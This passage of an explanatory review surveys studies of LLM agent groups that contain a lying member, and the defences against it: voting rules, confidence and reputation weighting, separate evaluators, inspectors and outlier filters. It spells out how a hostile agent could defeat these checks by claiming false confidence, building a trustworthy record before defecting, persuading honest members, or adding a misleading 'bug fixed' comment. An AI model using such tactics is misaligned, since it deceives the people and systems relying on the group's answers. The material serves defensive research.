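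This was the worst case they found. In milder tests, where every helper had the whole passage, one such liar lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, and from 98.2% to 71.8% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The liar in these tests also read the honest helpers' responses before writing its own, which seems to have weakened its argument.

Wolf and colleagues moved three liars between the layers. Accuracy was 64.2% with all three in the second layer, next to the final model. It fell to 23.2% with all three in the first layer, because the honest helpers in the second layer read only false responses and passed the errors on. When second-layer liars ignored what they had read, however, being closer to the final model made them more harmful.

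On ordinary chatbot questions, a single liar cancelled the benefit of having a group. An automated judge preferred Llama-3.1-70B's replies to those of a GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time when Llama had honest helpers. This fell to 37.9% with one strong liar in the second layer, about the same as the 38.1% that Llama scored alone.

### When the chair is hostile

In the main comparisons of all three studies, the member that gave the final answer was honest. A hostile chair can report a wrong answer no matter what its advisers tell it. A hierarchy's safety therefore depends heavily on whether the developer has good reason to trust the chair.

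Suppose one of five members is hostile, nobody knows which, and the developer picks a chair at random. If the group is right in a share a of cases when its chair is honest, it is right in 0.8a of all cases, since the hostile member becomes chair one time in five. A majority vote without discussion, with honest members that are each right 70% of the time, gives 65.2%. The chair does better only if

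0.8a > 65.2%, or a > 81.5%.

If an honest chair ignored its advisers and was right 70% of the time, the group would be right only 56% of the time. A randomly chosen chair is worthwhile only if it is much better at choosing among the others' answers than at answering alone.

The case for a chair is stronger when the developer runs the chair and the advisers come from outside. The developer then relies on one trusted member, but it can secure that member more easily than it can vet every adviser. It could also have the advisers vote and let the chair only break ties, which would give a hostile chair less power.

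### How many members must agree?

A group can also protect itself by requiring more than a simple majority. Take the same five members, one of them hostile, with two possible answers and no discussion. Under a four-vote rule, the group is right only if all four honest members are right, which happens with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240. It is wrong if at least three of them err and their votes combine with the hostile one:

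4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084.

| Votes needed | Right | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 65.2% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Four of five | 24.0% | 8.4% | 67.6% |
| All five | 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Raising the requirement from three votes to four prevents about three quarters of the wrong answers but leaves two thirds of the questions undecided. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrong answers but gives the hostile member a veto. Without discussion, even five honest members would all choose the right answer only 16.8% of the time. Any further agreement has to come from discussion, which gives the hostile member a chance to persuade the others.

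*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared decision rules in groups of three honest Llama 3 agents with different expert roles. Under some rules, the agents talked until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed on one solution. Under others, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted. Groups that had to agree scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions, while groups that voted scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning questions. Almost all of the advantage on reasoning came from two of the three question sets, reading comprehension and murder mysteries, and the two kinds of rule were practically equal on the third.

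Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that agreement makes a group harder to manipulate because several members have to check a solution. Their example is a vote that favoured an answer that sounded right but contained errors. However, their groups had no adversarial member, and other results suggest that members did not check solutions closely. Under the agreement rules, groups settled after 1.42 rounds on average, and requiring unanimity was about as accurate as requiring a majority. When members could approve as many solutions as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

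Requiring unanimity may add no protection if members are agreeable enough to accept the adversary's answer in the first round or two. It also pressures honest dissenters to give in, as in the judging panels that abandoned correct majority answers when they had to agree.

### Votes weighted by confidence

A group might do better by giving more weight to its more confident members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that does this. Each member gives an answer and has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each member first adopts the answer of a more confident member it can communicate with, if there is one. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

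In the planet example, the rule can shut the adversarial member out:

| Member | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | Jupiter | 0.90 |
| B, honest | Jupiter | 0.80 |
| C, honest but mistaken | Saturn | 0.40 |
| D, adversarial | Saturn | 0.30 |

A majority vote would be tied. Under the weighted rule, C switches to Jupiter because A is more confident, while D refuses to switch. Even if C keeps its old score, Jupiter's average is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40)/3 = 0.70, compared with D's 0.30, so the group answers Jupiter.

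Now suppose D can choose its own score and claims 0.99. A, B and C each see that D is more confident than they are and adopt its answer. The group unanimously answers Saturn, although D was the only member trying to mislead it.

Leaving out the first step would not fix the rule. If A, B and C all correctly answer Jupiter with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, their average is 0.80, and D's false answer, Saturn, still wins with 0.99. Adding the scores instead of averaging them would help, because Jupiter would then have 2.40 and Saturn 0.99. As long as no score can exceed 1, adding the scores limits D's influence, as a majority vote does.

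Zheng and colleagues obtained the scores either by asking members how confident they were or by using a small classifier trained to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether its answer was correct. They tested both methods in an extreme case, with six faulty members out of seven. When every member could communicate with every other, groups using members' stated confidence answered 90% of mathematics problems correctly but only 30% of safety questions, which tested whether members responded appropriately to a request. Groups using the classifier answered all the questions of both types correctly.

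These results provide little evidence about skilled liars. The experiments combined stronger and weaker models and used questions chosen because the weaker models tended to get them wrong, so incompetence may explain much of the faulty members' behaviour. Each task had only ten questions, and a perfect score on ten is compatible with a true failure rate of more than a quarter.

The classifier might expose a lying agent if its internal activity differs from that of a model giving an answer it considers right. But the developer needs access to every model's internals, which is rarely possible with agents from other companies. If outside agents report their own readings, the adversary can invent them as easily as it can claim confidence. Either method also suppresses honest disagreement, because a correct but hesitant member adopts a confident member's answer before the group decides.

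### Votes weighted by past reliability

A record of past answers is harder to fake than a claim of confidence. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe an earlier system, Trusted MultiLLMN, that replaces equal votes with votes weighted by reputation. If members err independently and each is right with a known probability p, the best weight for a choice between two answers is

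w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Under this rule, a member that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, so its vote doesn't count. A member that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 2.94. An adversarial member that lies constantly soon loses its influence.

A patient adversary can gain influence by answering honestly until the question it cares about comes up. Suppose D answers easy questions honestly until it has a 95% accuracy record, while the three honest members have records of 70%. D's weight is then 2.94, and the other three have a combined weight of 2.54, so D can overrule them. Capping weights at 1.5, for example, would let any two honest members outvote D, but a cap would also give a real expert less influence.

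The group also has to learn which past answers were right. If it instead measures reliability by how often a member agreed with the group's final answer, it penalises members that were right when the group was wrong and rewards members that conformed.

### Separate judges

Jo and Park's own system separates the agents that answer from the agents that judge. Worker agents answer without seeing one another's work. Evaluators then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains illogical reasoning. The system combines the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, which extends the median to several scores at once, and picks the answer with the highest result. One evaluator that gives full marks to a false answer and zero to the rest has little effect, provided most evaluators are honest.

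This arrangement removes the main danger of debate because the workers don't talk to each other, so a hostile one can't win allies. It also avoids two weaknesses of a rotating leader. A hostile leader can waste a round by proposing an answer that the others reject, and a mediocre leader's answer can pass even when another member has a better one.

But the evaluators still read the hostile worker's argument, and protecting their scores doesn't help if the argument convinces them all. Jo and Park report that the system tolerates hostile agents, but they created the hostile workers by inserting advertisements into answers and changing numbers at random. Such answers should be easier to reject than a careful defence of a plausible falsehood. Most of the evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also stronger models than the workers.

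Judging also takes a lot of computation. With nine workers and five evaluators, each question requires 45 evaluations, although an evaluator can score several answers in one reply. The workers also can't correct one another's honest mistakes. If a worker finds the decisive fact but draws the wrong conclusion from it, no other worker can use that fact.

### Challengers and inspectors

A developer can also add checks to the existing structure. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried this in the two structures whose performance had dropped most. In one version, they gave every agent permission to challenge other members' work. In another, they added an inspector, an agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before passing it on. The table shows the share of programming problems that Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, solved with each check.

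| | No check | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Secretly hostile coder | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Altered messages from the coder | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

These checks recovered up to 96.4% of lost performance, as Huang, Zhou and colleagues write in their summary for the 2025 conference ICML. The paper's abstract instead describes the figure as a share of errors. It comes from the row with the hostile coder, where the chain lost 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9 points and both checks together won back 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7. With altered messages, the same calculation gives 93.2%. Neither percentage is the share of individual mistakes that the inspector caught.

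These are impressive recoveries, but computer programs are a favourable case because a reader can trace what they do, and Self-collaboration also runs them. An inspector has much less to check when the question is where a minor painter was born. Even with programs, the agents sometimes trusted claims about the code over the code itself. In one example, all six systems rejected a faulty program, then accepted it once it included a comment saying that the bug was fixed. An inspector built on the same model could make the same mistake.

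Permission to challenge adds little computation beyond some extra messages. It doesn't seem to have harmed the honest group, since the drop from 76.2% to 74.6% is only two or three problems. On questions without a clear test, though, it could prolong discussions, as warnings about sabotage do. The adversarial member can also use the permission to challenge correct work until its author gives in.

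An inspector requires more computation and more trust. If five members talk for four rounds, it must process 20 messages, which roughly doubles the number of model calls. Because it sees every message and can rewrite any of them, a hostile inspector would be in a stronger position than any ordinary member. An honest but mistaken inspector could also do serious harm. If it wrongly identifies Saturn as the planet with the shortest day, it will change every answer of "Jupiter" to "Saturn", and the group will never see that anyone disagreed. An inspector that attaches its objections to a message without changing it would let members judge for themselves.

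### Filtering out the odd one out

Wolf and colleagues tested checks for an answer that differs from the others. They ran these checks on their worst case, in which the passage was split and one of the three helpers closest to the final model lied.

| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which helpers resemble each other | 55% |
| Repeat the last step with every combination of helpers, then vote | 61% |
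| Repeat the last step, drop the less common kind of answer, then combine the rest | 80% |
| Drop the helper that differs from the other two | 82% |
| No liar | 92% |

Voting over combinations probably did so poorly because the liar takes part in most of them. Three helpers form seven combinations, counting single helpers, pairs and all three, and the liar belongs to four. If the final model accepts the liar's answer in all four, the false answer wins the vote. The procedure also runs the final model seven times.

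The most successful check was also one of the least computationally demanding. It converts each helper's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the three texts into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster. The final model runs only once. This check restored the group's full performance on the ordinary chatbot questions.

With three texts and two clusters, however, the filter always discards one helper, even when all three are honest. In the passage test, losing one helper's contribution lowered the score by only about 3 points, but the filter, like a median, can discard the only helper that has the decisive part of the passage or the right answer.
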